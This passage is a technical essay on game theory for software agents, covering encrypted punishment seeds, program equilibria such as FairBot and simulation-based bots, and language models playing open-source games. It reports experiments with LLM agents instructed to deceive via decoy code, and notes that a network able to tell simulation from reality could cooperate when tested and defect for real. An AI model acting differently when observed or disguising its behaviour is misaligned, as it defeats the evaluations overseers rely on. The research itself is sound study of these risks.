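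A faster computer helps an agent little when the seed is long. An agent that could test 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need about 10 trillion years to try every 128-bit seed. If it were a million times faster, the punishers could restore the original search time by making the seed 20 bits longer.

A better method of attack could defeat the punishment. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* gives the example of a guessing game in which a player seals a choice in an envelope. The players can replace the envelope with an encrypted message. An opponent with limited computing power learns nothing from the message, but an opponent with unlimited power can read it and win every time. Similarly, in the rock-paper-scissors example, a kibitzer that could recover the seed would know who was about to lose and could name the winning action for that player. It would then gain 2 in every round of its own punishment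 instead of losing 2/3.

Punishers may be able to tell when this happens. In the H/T game, player 3 should guess right half the time, so twenty correct guesses in a row would happen by luck about once in a million tries. The punishers could then switch to another encryption scheme or go back to randomising independently, which still holds player 3 to 3/4. With independent randomising, the group could no longer enforce the 0.7 plan but could still enforce any plan that gives player 3 more than 3/4. Player 3 could hide its advantage by sometimes guessing wrong on purpose, but that would reduce its gain.

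Another danger is that a punisher gives the deviator the seed, perhaps in return for a share of the winnings. The theorem does not rule this out because an equilibrium only has to be safe against one player changing its strategy at a time.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Some AI developers now have better methods of attacking cryptography than other people do. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in particular software. The companies did not name the affected schemes and are withholding their methods. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

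Three days earlier, US agencies had said that the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The clearest public hint about which systems are affected comes from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his unofficial advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

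Punishers could no longer count on their secret if they used one of the schemes affected by the discoveries and the deviator knew how to exploit it. But the theorem requires only that some secure public-key scheme exists, which the announcement doesn't contradict, so the punishers can keep the same three phases and replace the encryption. If Prince's hint is right, however, agents that communicate only through their moves will give the deviator about 24 times as many unpunished rounds, because ML-KEM keys are much longer than elliptic-curve keys.

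ML-KEM is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic has separately published results about lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, describes a new attack on the structured lattices that ML-KEM uses, which runs in quasi-polynomial time on a large quantum computer. Breaking ML-KEM-512 this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation, but are still far from practical. Other researchers have used the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

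None of these attacks runs in polynomial time, so structured lattices could still provide the kind of encryption the theorem requires. According to CIRG, Anthropic also found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for them. CIRG nevertheless expects the new attack to improve and recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Punishers could exchange two seeds under unrelated schemes and use both seeds in every round, so that a deviator would have to break both schemes, though this would make the exchange longer.

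AI models had already weakened particular schemes earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for parties who already share a key. The three-phase strategy uses no signatures, so the attack on HAWK does not affect it. The strategy could use a cipher like AES as its pseudorandom function, but the attack on the shortened version does not affect full AES.

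A more serious possibility is that no public-key scheme is secure. The cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed AI's growing skill at finding weaknesses, except if "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Minicrypt is Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which pseudorandom functions exist but public-key encryption does not. In that world, the punishers could not create a secret in front of the deviator, but they could still use one they already had. Because nobody knows in advance who will deviate, a developer would have to prepare a separate seed for each possible deviator and give it to all the other agents. A group of ten agents would need ten seeds, and each agent would hold nine.

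## The view that agents can read each other's programs instead of threatening

Every agreement so far has depended on future rounds, because players could respond to cheating only after it happened. Software agents may be able to respond sooner if they can read each other's programs before they act. Each program could then cooperate only with programs that would cooperate in return. This would allow agents to cooperate even in a game they play once, without exchanging keys or being patient.

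In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and returns an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different one. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits J. V. Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz with developing it further in 2004.

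Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise, so the only computation it needs is comparing two texts. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects against them and they get at most 1, so both players submitting it is an equilibrium.

The weakness is that the programs' texts have to match exactly. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if somebody from a different community writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions will defect on each other. Renaming a variable is enough to cause this. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written.

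### Programs that search for proofs

FairBot, a program from 2014, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can describe programs encoded as numbers. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. An opponent therefore gets at most 1 by defecting, and its best reply is to cooperate.

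Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, but this is less obvious, since each must find a proof about the other's search for a proof. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) explains why. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P is true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the axioms also prove "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, says that whenever the axioms prove a statement of this form, they also prove P. So a proof of P exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

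FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting against them. PrudentBot takes advantage of them by adding a second condition. It cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

FairBot cannot be implemented as described, because no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. According to Oesterheld, Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters still cooperates with its copy if k is large enough. This works because a single argument covers every k above some threshold. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing out k, which takes a number of characters proportional to log k. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit and fits within it once k is large enough.

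Finding the proof is hard because, with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call the search computationally impractical. They proved theorems about what such programs would do instead of running the programs, and used a computer to check every proof.

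Proving that a search fails can be even harder. To prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search finds nothing, which amounts to proving that no short proof derives a contradiction from the axioms. If both searches have the same limit, PrudentBot's proof may be too long to fit within it. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open problem about the length of such proofs. PrudentBot may therefore need a larger limit than its opponent, and nobody knows how much larger.

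Duclaux and colleagues also showed that FairBot defects against a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof, so the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while the other program cooperates, which gives FairBot 5 and the other program 0.

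### Programs that simulate each other

Running the other program is much easier than proving something about it. But if two programs each begin by running the other, neither will ever finish. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action.

When this program meets a copy of itself, each simulation may start another, but every run has a probability ε of ending the chain. A chain therefore has 1/ε runs on average, including the first. The last run cooperates and the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 1/3, a chain has three runs on average, and only about one in 3,300 has more than 20.

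A larger ε saves computation but makes cheating more attractive. Suppose a deviator submits some other program that cooperates with probability q. Because this program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, q is all that matters, however elaborate the program is. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q, so the deviator's expected payoff is

3qc + 5(1 − q)c + (1 − q)(1 − c) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

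The expression above is highest at full cooperation (q = 1) exactly when ε ≤ 1/3, so full cooperation is a best reply only up to that limit. Pure defection (q = 0) gives 1 + 4ε, which exceeds the 3 from full cooperation only when ε is above 1/2, but between 1/3 and 1/2 a deviator can still gain by cooperating some of the time. When ε is 0.4, for example, pure defection gives 2.6, while cooperating five times out of six gives about 3.02. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a limit of 2/3, but for a game in which defecting on a cooperator gives 4 instead of 5.

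The limit of 1/3 also has a counterpart in repeated games. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Against tit for tat, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and 0 in two rounds instead of 3 and 3. With a discount factor of γ, the player gains nothing by this if 5 ≤ 3 + 3γ, or γ ≥ 2/3. The probability of running another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the discount factor, so the same condition gives ε ≤ 1/3. The threat of retaliation therefore remains, but the retaliation happens inside the simulation.

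Simulation is less safe than proof against programs that don't cooperate. With ε = 1/3, a player running Oesterheld's program gets only 2/3 on average against a program that always defects, while FairBot would get 1, the player's threat value.

Oesterheld proved that FairBot and the simulating program also cooperate with each other, by an argument much like the one for two FairBots. The simulating program sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects, so PrudentBot has to be changed slightly to require only that the other program defect against such a program with probability at least 1 − ε. With that change, PrudentBot and the simulating program cooperate too. Tennenholtz's program does not cooperate with any of them.

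### Threat values in program games

In Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games, players still rely on threats. With suitable restrictions on the programs, players can sustain a set of payoffs if and only if they can produce it by randomising independently and it gives each player at least its threat value. The programs follow the plan if everyone has submitted the agreed code. If one player has submitted different code, the other programs play the mix of actions that holds that player to its threat value.

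The punishers therefore face the same computation as in a repeated game, which is NP-hard in general with three or more players. Somebody has to do this computation before submitting the programs. As before, a milder punishment may be enough.

Patience no longer matters when programs can read each other. Players in a repeated game need it because a deviator profits for at least one round before the punishment starts. With readable programs, a deviator never gets that profitable round, so no player gains by deviating from a plan that gives each player at least as much as punishment would.

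Open code makes secrets harder to keep. If the punishers' programs in the H/T game contained a shared seed, player 3's program could read it. The programs can still draw private random numbers when they run, but these numbers are independent, so player 3 can always get at least 3/4.

### Three or more simulating programs

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to three players. If every run simulates both other programs with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. With ε = 1/3, that average is more than one, so the simulations may never end.

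Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, does not always work either. In a game from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving everyone 3 and taking 8 for themselves, while player 1 can move 3 from one of them to the other. Everyone gets 6 if all cooperate, but player 2 gets 11 if it alone defects. Deterring this requires both player 3 to defect and player 1 to move 3 away from player 2, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1's program simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whom to punish, because player 2 may have been punishing player 3.

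Cooper and colleagues' solution is to simulate a whole repeated game. All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many come before the first one below ε and uses that count as the number of earlier rounds. If the count is zero, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence to compute what each would have done in each earlier round, and responds to that history. The simulated programs cannot detect that they are being simulated.

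If each program started every simulation from scratch, this would take about a million runs with three players and ten earlier rounds, and the expected running time would be infinite for small ε. But only 30 of those runs are distinct, so a program can store and reuse their results. The expected running time is then polynomial in 1/ε, as long as the programs respond to a history in polynomial time.

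These programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its threat value if they share random numbers, but sometimes can't if they don't. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates share 30 gold pieces, 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates both hire a lawyer, they can secure 9 for everybody, but a single lawyer is no use against a defector.

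Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout each simulation. Pirates 2 and 3 run separate simulations with different random numbers, so each has a 1/4 chance of seeing only cooperation. They both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 pirate 1 gets from full cooperation, so these programs can't sustain it.

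Tennenholtz's copy-matching programs could sustain it, because each pirate's threat value is at most 9. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs can sustain everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Exactly what these programs can sustain is an open question.

### Agents that learn instead of reading code

Agents with limited computing power may also be able to cooperate in one-shot games without reading any code. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) study agents that make decisions repeatedly but care only about the reward for the current decision. Such an agent considers many hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended action and a predicted reward. It must keep testing hypotheses whose predicted reward is higher than it expects to get, and may reject them only if the actual rewards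 fall short of the predictions.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction among its hypotheses in every round. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays what it promised and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents can learn to cooperate. A hypothesis might recommend defecting and predict a payoff of 5, but if the other agent also defects whenever the first agent tests this hypothesis, the payoff is only 1 and the hypothesis loses credibility. For any outcome that gives each player more than it can guarantee with a single fixed action, some pair of these agents will get arbitrarily close to that outcome in the long run. This guaranteed payoff can be lower than the player's threat value. In matching pennies, it is −1, while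 the threat value is 0. The result guarantees only that suitable pairs exist, so two agents from different developers might learn to defect instead.

### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, almost all work on program games was theoretical. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants submitted arbitrary programs that could read each other's code. The top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models make such games more practical because they can interpret code that wasn't designed for proofs.

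Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand strategies. They showed the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the researchers hid the strategies' names. When they also replaced nearly all the remaining names in the code with random strings, it still got 84% correct. Programs that use random numbers were harder for the models to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but an agent that relies on such predictions will sometimes cooperate with a defector or punish a cooperator.

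In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and for the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking coins of the wrong colour. Each program received its opponent's current code when it ran. The agents played ten matches, and after each one they saw the results and the opponent's code and wrote new programs. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped.

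The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. Although the programs could have based cooperation on the code, they mostly ended up relying on retaliation in later rounds. A match with only one round would have better tested whether models can cooperate without retaliation.

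Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned to disguise a program that looked one move ahead by adding a decoy function that resembled a simpler rule, but it left the decoy out of the program it submitted. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated evolution among cooperative, deceptive and score-maximising agents. Populations playing the Prisoner's Dilemma could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, while in the Coin Game the score-maximising agents took over.

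Another model, DeepSeek-V3, was also asked to write programs that cooperate with similar programs rather than only with exact copies. In ten matches of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both players had cooperated in the previous round. Both programs in each match came from the same model with the same instructions, so this is weak evidence that programs from different developers would recognise each other.

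Glass has players submit strategies in plain language instead of code. One player can split 60 units equally or keep them all, and a language model decides by applying that player's strategy to the text of the other player's strategy. "Mirror", which shares only with strategies that would share with it, won a tournament of nine strategies. "Selfish", which always keeps everything, came last. Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions, and two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of them.

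When Mirror meets itself, its rule allows both sharing and taking, and the model chose sharing. FairBot and Oesterheld's program settle this case by design, but Mirror's result depends on the model's tendencies. Misreadings also cause large losses. By Glass's calculation, a strategy loses about five times as much when another player wrongly refuses to share with it as when it wrongly shares once itself.

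### Can agents trust the code they see?

Programs can condition on each other's code only if that code reveals what the other agent will do. Suppose instead that each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but plays any action the player likes. Duclaux and colleagues proved that fixed choices of program can then sustain in equilibrium only the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

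Reading an agent's program would not reliably show how the agent will behave if it could publish one program and run another, or if the program's behaviour depended on hidden data. Smart contracts, programs that a blockchain network runs publicly, avoid much of this problem, but most agents run on their owners' computers. For those agents, the other side would need independent assurance about which program is running, which reading the code would not provide.

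Large neural networks raise a different difficulty, because it is hard to prove anything about their behaviour even with their code and all their parameters. The other side can still simulate a network if it has enough computing power, but this works only if the network can't distinguish the simulation from the real game. A network that could tell them apart would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and get a payoff of 5. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests of AI systems have the same weakness when a system can recognise that it is being tested.

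Partial information about an opponent's program may be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight fixed programs, none of them language models, that received only probabilities for which program they were facing. Each program cooperated if the probability of facing an opponent it would cooperate with was high enough. With a threshold of 50%, full cooperation became an equilibrium once a signal based on behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, or once a signal based on similarity of code removed 7%. With a threshold of 80%, a signal based on behaviour had to remove 48%, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures depend on the choice of programs. The signals were also never faked, whereas a real agent might imitate a cooperative program to exploit others.

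Even when agents can read each other's code perfectly, they still have to agree on a target. FairBot, PrudentBot and Oesterheld's program are compatible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious choice. In the earlier game between A and B, programs with different targets punished each other. Reading each other's code would reveal the disagreement, but they would still punish each other if each punishes any departure from its own target.

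## Would the punishers carry out the punishment?

In the usual proof of the folk theorem, the punishers hold a deviator to its threat value forever, however much this lowers their own payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can't do better than to punish, because defecting is the best reply to a player who always defects. In many other games, the punishers would do better to stop punishing. A deviator who expects them to stop has no reason to fear the threat.

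### A boycott that costs too much

Suppose players 1 and 2 each decide whether to trade with player 3, who decides at the same time how to pay them. If both trade, the payoffs are as follows.

| Player 3's choice | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay both fairly | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cheat player 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pay player 2 a bonus | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A player who refuses to trade gets 0. If only one of them trades, that player gets the amount in the table and player 3 gets 3. If neither trades, player 3 gets 0.

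The players agree on fair payment, and players 1 and 2 threaten to boycott player 3 forever if it cheats. Cheating would then give player 3 an average of 5(1 − γ), which is no better than 3 when γ is at least 0.4, so these strategies are a Nash equilibrium. But once player 3 has cheated, the boycott gives players 1 and 2 nothing for the rest of the game. If they kept trading with player 3 while it cheated, player 1 would get 1 per round and player 2 would get 3, and player 2 loses nothing from the cheating. If player 3 expects them to keep trading, it will cheat in every round.

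Players can avoid empty threats by responding to a deviation with a one-shot Nash equilibrium in every later round, since no player gains by departing from it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit James Friedman with showing that this supports any plan that gives every player more than the one-shot equilibrium does, provided the players are patient enough. But finding a one-shot equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, and playing one may not hurt the deviator. In the trading game, the only one-shot equilibrium is for players 1 and 2 to trade and player 3 to cheat, which gives player 3 its highest payoff.

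### Short punishments and rewards

The punishers would lose less from a short boycott followed by a return to fair payment, but player 2 would still have no reason to join. It gets 3 in every round if it keeps trading, but if it joins, it gets 0 during the boycott and 3 afterward. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to reward the players who carried out the punishment.

In the trading game, players 1 and 2 could boycott player 3 for N rounds. Player 3 would then pay player 2 the bonus in every round. If player 1 or 2 breaks the boycott, the players switch permanently to the one-shot equilibrium, and player 2 never gets its bonus.

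Player 3 is most tempted to cheat while it is paying the bonus, because it then gets only 2 a round. Cheating brings 5 immediately, then 0 for N rounds, then 2 again. This is no better than continuing to pay when

5 ≤ 2(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ).

With N = 1 the right-hand side is always below 4, so one round is too short. Two rounds are enough if γ is at least about 0.82. Player 2 prefers joining a two-round boycott to trading throughout if 4γ² ≥ 3, or γ is at least about 0.87. Player 1 needs less patience, since it gets only 1 a round if the boycott fails. A two-round boycott is therefore credible when γ is at least about 0.87.

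A longer boycott can be less credible. With γ at 0.9, player 2 averages 3.24 by joining a two-round boycott, but only 2.92 by joining a three-round one, which is less than the 3 it gets by trading.

In the trading game, the players can easily punish whoever breaks the boycott by playing the one-shot equilibrium, which denies player 2 its bonus and leaves player 1 cheated. In general, Fudenberg and Maskin have the others punish a reluctant punisher just as they would punish the original deviator, and then reward whoever took part. Earlier proofs, for players who do not discount the future, used longer and longer punishments for those who failed to punish. With discounting, this can fail because rounds far in the future matter too little to make each new threat harsh enough.

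A punisher who randomises may also prefer one of the actions in its mix and play it too often. The others may not notice, because they see only its actions and not the probabilities behind them. Fudenberg and Maskin use rewards here too, adjusting them so that a punisher has no reason to favour one action. Punishers who share a secret seed can avoid this problem because each can work out what the others should have played.

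With two players, Fudenberg and Maskin's result covers every plan that gives both more than their threat values. Each player holds the other down for a fixed number of rounds, and they start again if either breaks off early. With three or more, the players need some way to reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator equally. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where this is impossible. Three players each choose one of two actions, and everyone gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so every threat value is 0. But in every round, some two players each give the same action a probability of at least 1/2, so the third can get at least 1/4 by choosing it too. If a is the lowest average that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give, then

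a ≥ (1 − γ)/4 + γa,

which means that a is at least 1/4. The players therefore can't sustain a plan worth 0.1 to each of them, however patient they are. This hardly matters in practice, because all three would rather have a better plan.

### When the punishers are programs

The three-phase encrypted punishment described earlier also requires the punishers to keep the deviator's payoff low forever, so Halpern and colleagues accept that the punishers might not carry it out. They therefore define a computational subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium and show how to find one in polynomial time, again assuming secure public-key encryption.

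For ordinary strategies, subgame perfection requires a best reply after every history of moves. Programs with private memory need a stronger condition, because what they do next also depends on what they have stored. Halpern and colleagues' ε-equilibrium requires that no player can gain more than ε by switching to another polynomial-time program once the games are large enough. For subgame perfection, they require this from every history and every possible memory state, since a program could have overwritten its memory just before the round in question. A punisher may therefore have lost the seed, in which case it plays a fixed action until the punishment ends. The deviator's memory may also contain the punishers' secret keys.

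Halpern and colleagues also limit the length of the punishment, after which the players resume the plan where they left off. They rely on the tolerance ε rather than rewarding punishers or penalising those who fail to punish. If the key exchange and punishment together last L rounds, and r is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, a player can gain at most about (1 − γ)rL on the per-round scale by not punishing, which is less than ε if the players are patient enough.

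In the trading game, a one-round boycott followed by fair payment would deter player 3 if γ is at least 2/3. Player 2 would gain 3(1 − γ) by continuing to trade during the boycott, which is less than 0.01 when γ is above about 0.997. The boycott then satisfies the definition for ε = 0.01, even though player 2 would do slightly better by not joining. If player 2 acts on such a small gain, player 3 can cheat in every other round, get 3 from player 2 while player 1 boycotts alone, and average 4 instead of 3. Designers could probably prevent this by adding Fudenberg and Maskin's rewards, which would give player 2 a clear reason to join.

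An encrypted punishment has to last much longer than the boycott because the deviator may do well while the punishers exchange keys. Suppose each player has 10 actions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the allowed error is 0.01, and the punishers use the 513-round elliptic-curve exchange. The proof's formula gives a punishment of 514,000 rounds, which is enough even if the plan gives the deviator barely its threat value. If the plan instead gives the deviator 3 a round, its threat value is 0, and it can never get more than 5, then 343 rounds are enough for very patient players.

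### Programs with the secret built in

Once a punisher has broadcast its public key, some short program contains the matching secret key. In the toy RSA example, where the public key is 33 and 3, any program containing the number 7 qualifies. Perhaps nobody could find such a program for a real key, but it exists, so a definition that covers every program after every history must include it. The program could read the seed and predict the punishers' choices for as long as they used that seed. Permanent punishment with a single seed therefore fails the definition.

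Halpern and colleagues deal with this by limiting how long each key is used. Each punishment ends after a fixed number of rounds, and the next deviation leads to new keys and a new seed. A program that happens to contain the current secret can gain only until the current punishment ends, and that gain is worth less than ε to a patient player. No program can be guaranteed to contain the next keys before the punishers generate them.

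Replacing keys also means that if a punisher leaks the seed or a deviator breaks one key, the damage lasts for one punishment instead of the rest of the game.

### Programs that can always be improved

Game theorists usually show that cheating is unprofitable by finding the most profitable way to cheat and calculating its payoff. When punishment relies on encrypted messages, there may be no most profitable way to cheat. For any polynomial-time program, a slightly slower one that also runs in polynomial time may do better by spending more time trying to decrypt the messages.

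Halpern and colleagues instead convert every cheating program into a simpler kind. Suppose a program cheats, goes through the punishment, and then complies when play resumes at the same point. They consider two changes to it. In the first, the program restores the memory it had when it first cheated and cheats again. In the second, it does not cheat the first time and behaves as it would have after the punishment. Since the other players are in the same position at both times, at least one of these changes does not lower the program's payoff.

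Repeating this step produces a program that, over all the rounds that carry significant weight, either never cheats or cheats every time the players return to the plan. The argument would be trivial if players had unlimited computing power. Because their power is limited, Halpern and colleagues have to show that the program's size and running time stay polynomial after all these changes, each of which may involve simulating a longer history.

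As before, the worst case is that a program that always cheats does as well as possible throughout each key exchange. Even then, a long enough punishment keeps its average payoff too low to make cheating worthwhile.

### Other definitions of a credible threat

Researchers disagree about how much to require of players with limited computing power. According to Halpern and colleagues, Kol and Naor's *Games For Exchanging Information* requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium only after histories that can arise when everyone complies. The permanent boycott would pass this test, because the others boycott player 3 only if it has cheated.

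Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, argue that requiring the best possible play after every history is too strong, because of programs with secrets built in. They also show that requiring good play after most histories isn't enough. In one of their games, player 1 picks a random number and sends it in a scrambled form that no polynomial-time program can reverse. Player 2 wins 1 from player 1 by naming the original number and otherwise loses 1 to player 1. However, if both players send 0, each gets 2, and if only one does, each loses 2.

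If both players always avoid 0 and otherwise choose at random, player 2's strategy is nearly as good as any other after almost every message. But player 1 could send 0, knowing that player 2 would then do best to answer with 0, so player 2's plan never to answer with 0 is an empty threat.

Gradwohl and colleagues therefore propose a threat-free Nash equilibrium. A player faces an empty threat if it could gain by departing from its strategy, provided that both players then respond sensibly and make no empty threats. An equilibrium is threat-free if neither player ever faces one. Under this definition, player 2 may fail to unscramble a number, since that only benefits player 1, but it may not refuse to answer 0 with 0. The definition covers two players who take turns, so it doesn't apply to the trading game, where three players choose at once. Halpern and colleagues consider this definition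 much weaker than their own.

Halpern and colleagues' *Computational Extensive-Form Games* instead groups together histories that a polynomial-time player cannot tell apart and judges a strategy by its average payoff across the group. A program with one secret key built in does well after the history where that key is the right one, but not on average, so it no longer causes a problem. The definition covers games with more than two players, but not infinitely repeated games.

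This averaging seems closer to what matters in practice, because an agent can't switch to a program it has no way of finding. But averaging doesn't reduce what an agent loses by punishing. Player 2 knows exactly what it loses in a boycott, so it would need a reward under this definition too.

### Calling off the punishment

Subgame perfection only covers changes of strategy by one player at a time, but agents that can talk may agree to change their strategies together. Suppose player 3 has just cheated in the trading game and γ is 0.9. Carrying out the two-round boycott would give the players averages of 2.43, 3.24 and 1.62 from that point on. Player 3 could propose skipping the boycott and paying the bonus immediately, which would give them 3, 4 and 2. All three would gain, so they have reason to agree. But if player 3 expects them to call off every boycott, it can cheat in every round and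 get 5.

Permanent defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same weakness. Neither player can gain by cooperating alone, but both would prefer to start cooperating again. A punishment that benefits the punisher avoids this problem. The deviator must cooperate for one round while the other player defects, and then both return to cooperation. If the deviator refuses, they repeat the punishment round. The punisher gets 5 in that round, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. With these payoffs, the punishment works when γ is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for permanent defection.

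The trading game has no such remedy, because player 3 can get at least 3 as long as anyone trades with it. To hold it below that, players 1 and 2 must both refuse to trade with it at least some of the time. Everyone gets 0 while both refuse, so all three would gain by moving straight to whatever comes next.

*Renegotiation-Safe Protocols* (Pass and shelat, 2011) studies renegotiation among players with limited computing power. On their turn, a player can propose new strategies for everybody for the rest of the game. The proposal succeeds if it benefits the proposer and nobody can successfully renegotiate it later. Pass and shelat judge proposals by what a player expects before the game begins, which again avoids the problem of secrets built into a program. Some finite games, even with two players and two rounds, have no strategies that are safe from renegotiation.

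Pass and shelat apply this to secret sharing, in which each player holds one piece of a secret and enough pieces must be pooled to recover it. Each player wants to learn the secret but would prefer that few others do. Pass and shelat prove that no protocol with a fixed number of rounds can both get these players to cooperate and be safe from renegotiation. They can, however, construct a nearly safe protocol with two players who never renegotiate. These results are for finite games, but they suggest that a few agents known to reject new deals could make a threat credible. In the trading game, players 1 and 2 would both have to be such agents, since player 3 gets 3 if either of them trades.

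### Agents built to commit

A designer could build an agent that always carries out its punishments and ignores offers to call them off. If both punishers were like this, even the permanent boycott would be credible, and the players would need a γ of only 0.4 instead of 0.87. Some theoretical work assumes that agents can make commitments of this kind. For example, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a folk theorem for agents that can commit to revealing private information conditionally.

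Whether real agents can commit to punishing depends partly on their owners. Gradwohl and colleagues assume that players choose a program before the game and cannot change it later. But the owner of player 2's program loses 3 in every round of a boycott, so the owner has the same reason as player 2 to give in, and may be able to replace the program. An agent's refusal to renegotiate does little to deter others if its owner will renegotiate.

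To find out whether such threats are credible, researchers would need to test agents in games where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, the deviator can offer a better deal, and the owners can intervene. Before deciding whether to cheat, potential deviators would also need reliable evidence that nobody can change the program. If agents passed such tests, credibility would no longer be a reason to prefer rewards and short punishments. Short punishments would still be safer where agents sometimes mistake a fair payment for cheating, because a permanent boycott started by mistake would reduce each of the three players' payoffs by 3 a round for the rest of the game.

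## Can agents work out, and afford, their own best replies?

Even a threat that the punishers are certain to carry out deters an agent only if the agent can tell that cheating won't benefit it. In the examples so far, a few lines of arithmetic showed this, because we knew how the other players would respond to a deviation. An agent facing someone else's program has to work out its own best reply. This may take more time or memory than the agent has, or more computation than the reply is worth.

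### Replying to an automaton

A best reply is easiest to find when the opponent is a single automaton that the agent knows. The agent can draw a graph with one node for each of the automaton's states. From each node, each of the agent's actions has an arrow to the automaton's next state, labeled with the agent's payoff for that round. If the agent cares about its long-run average payoff, it only has to find the reachable loop with the highest average and a route to it.

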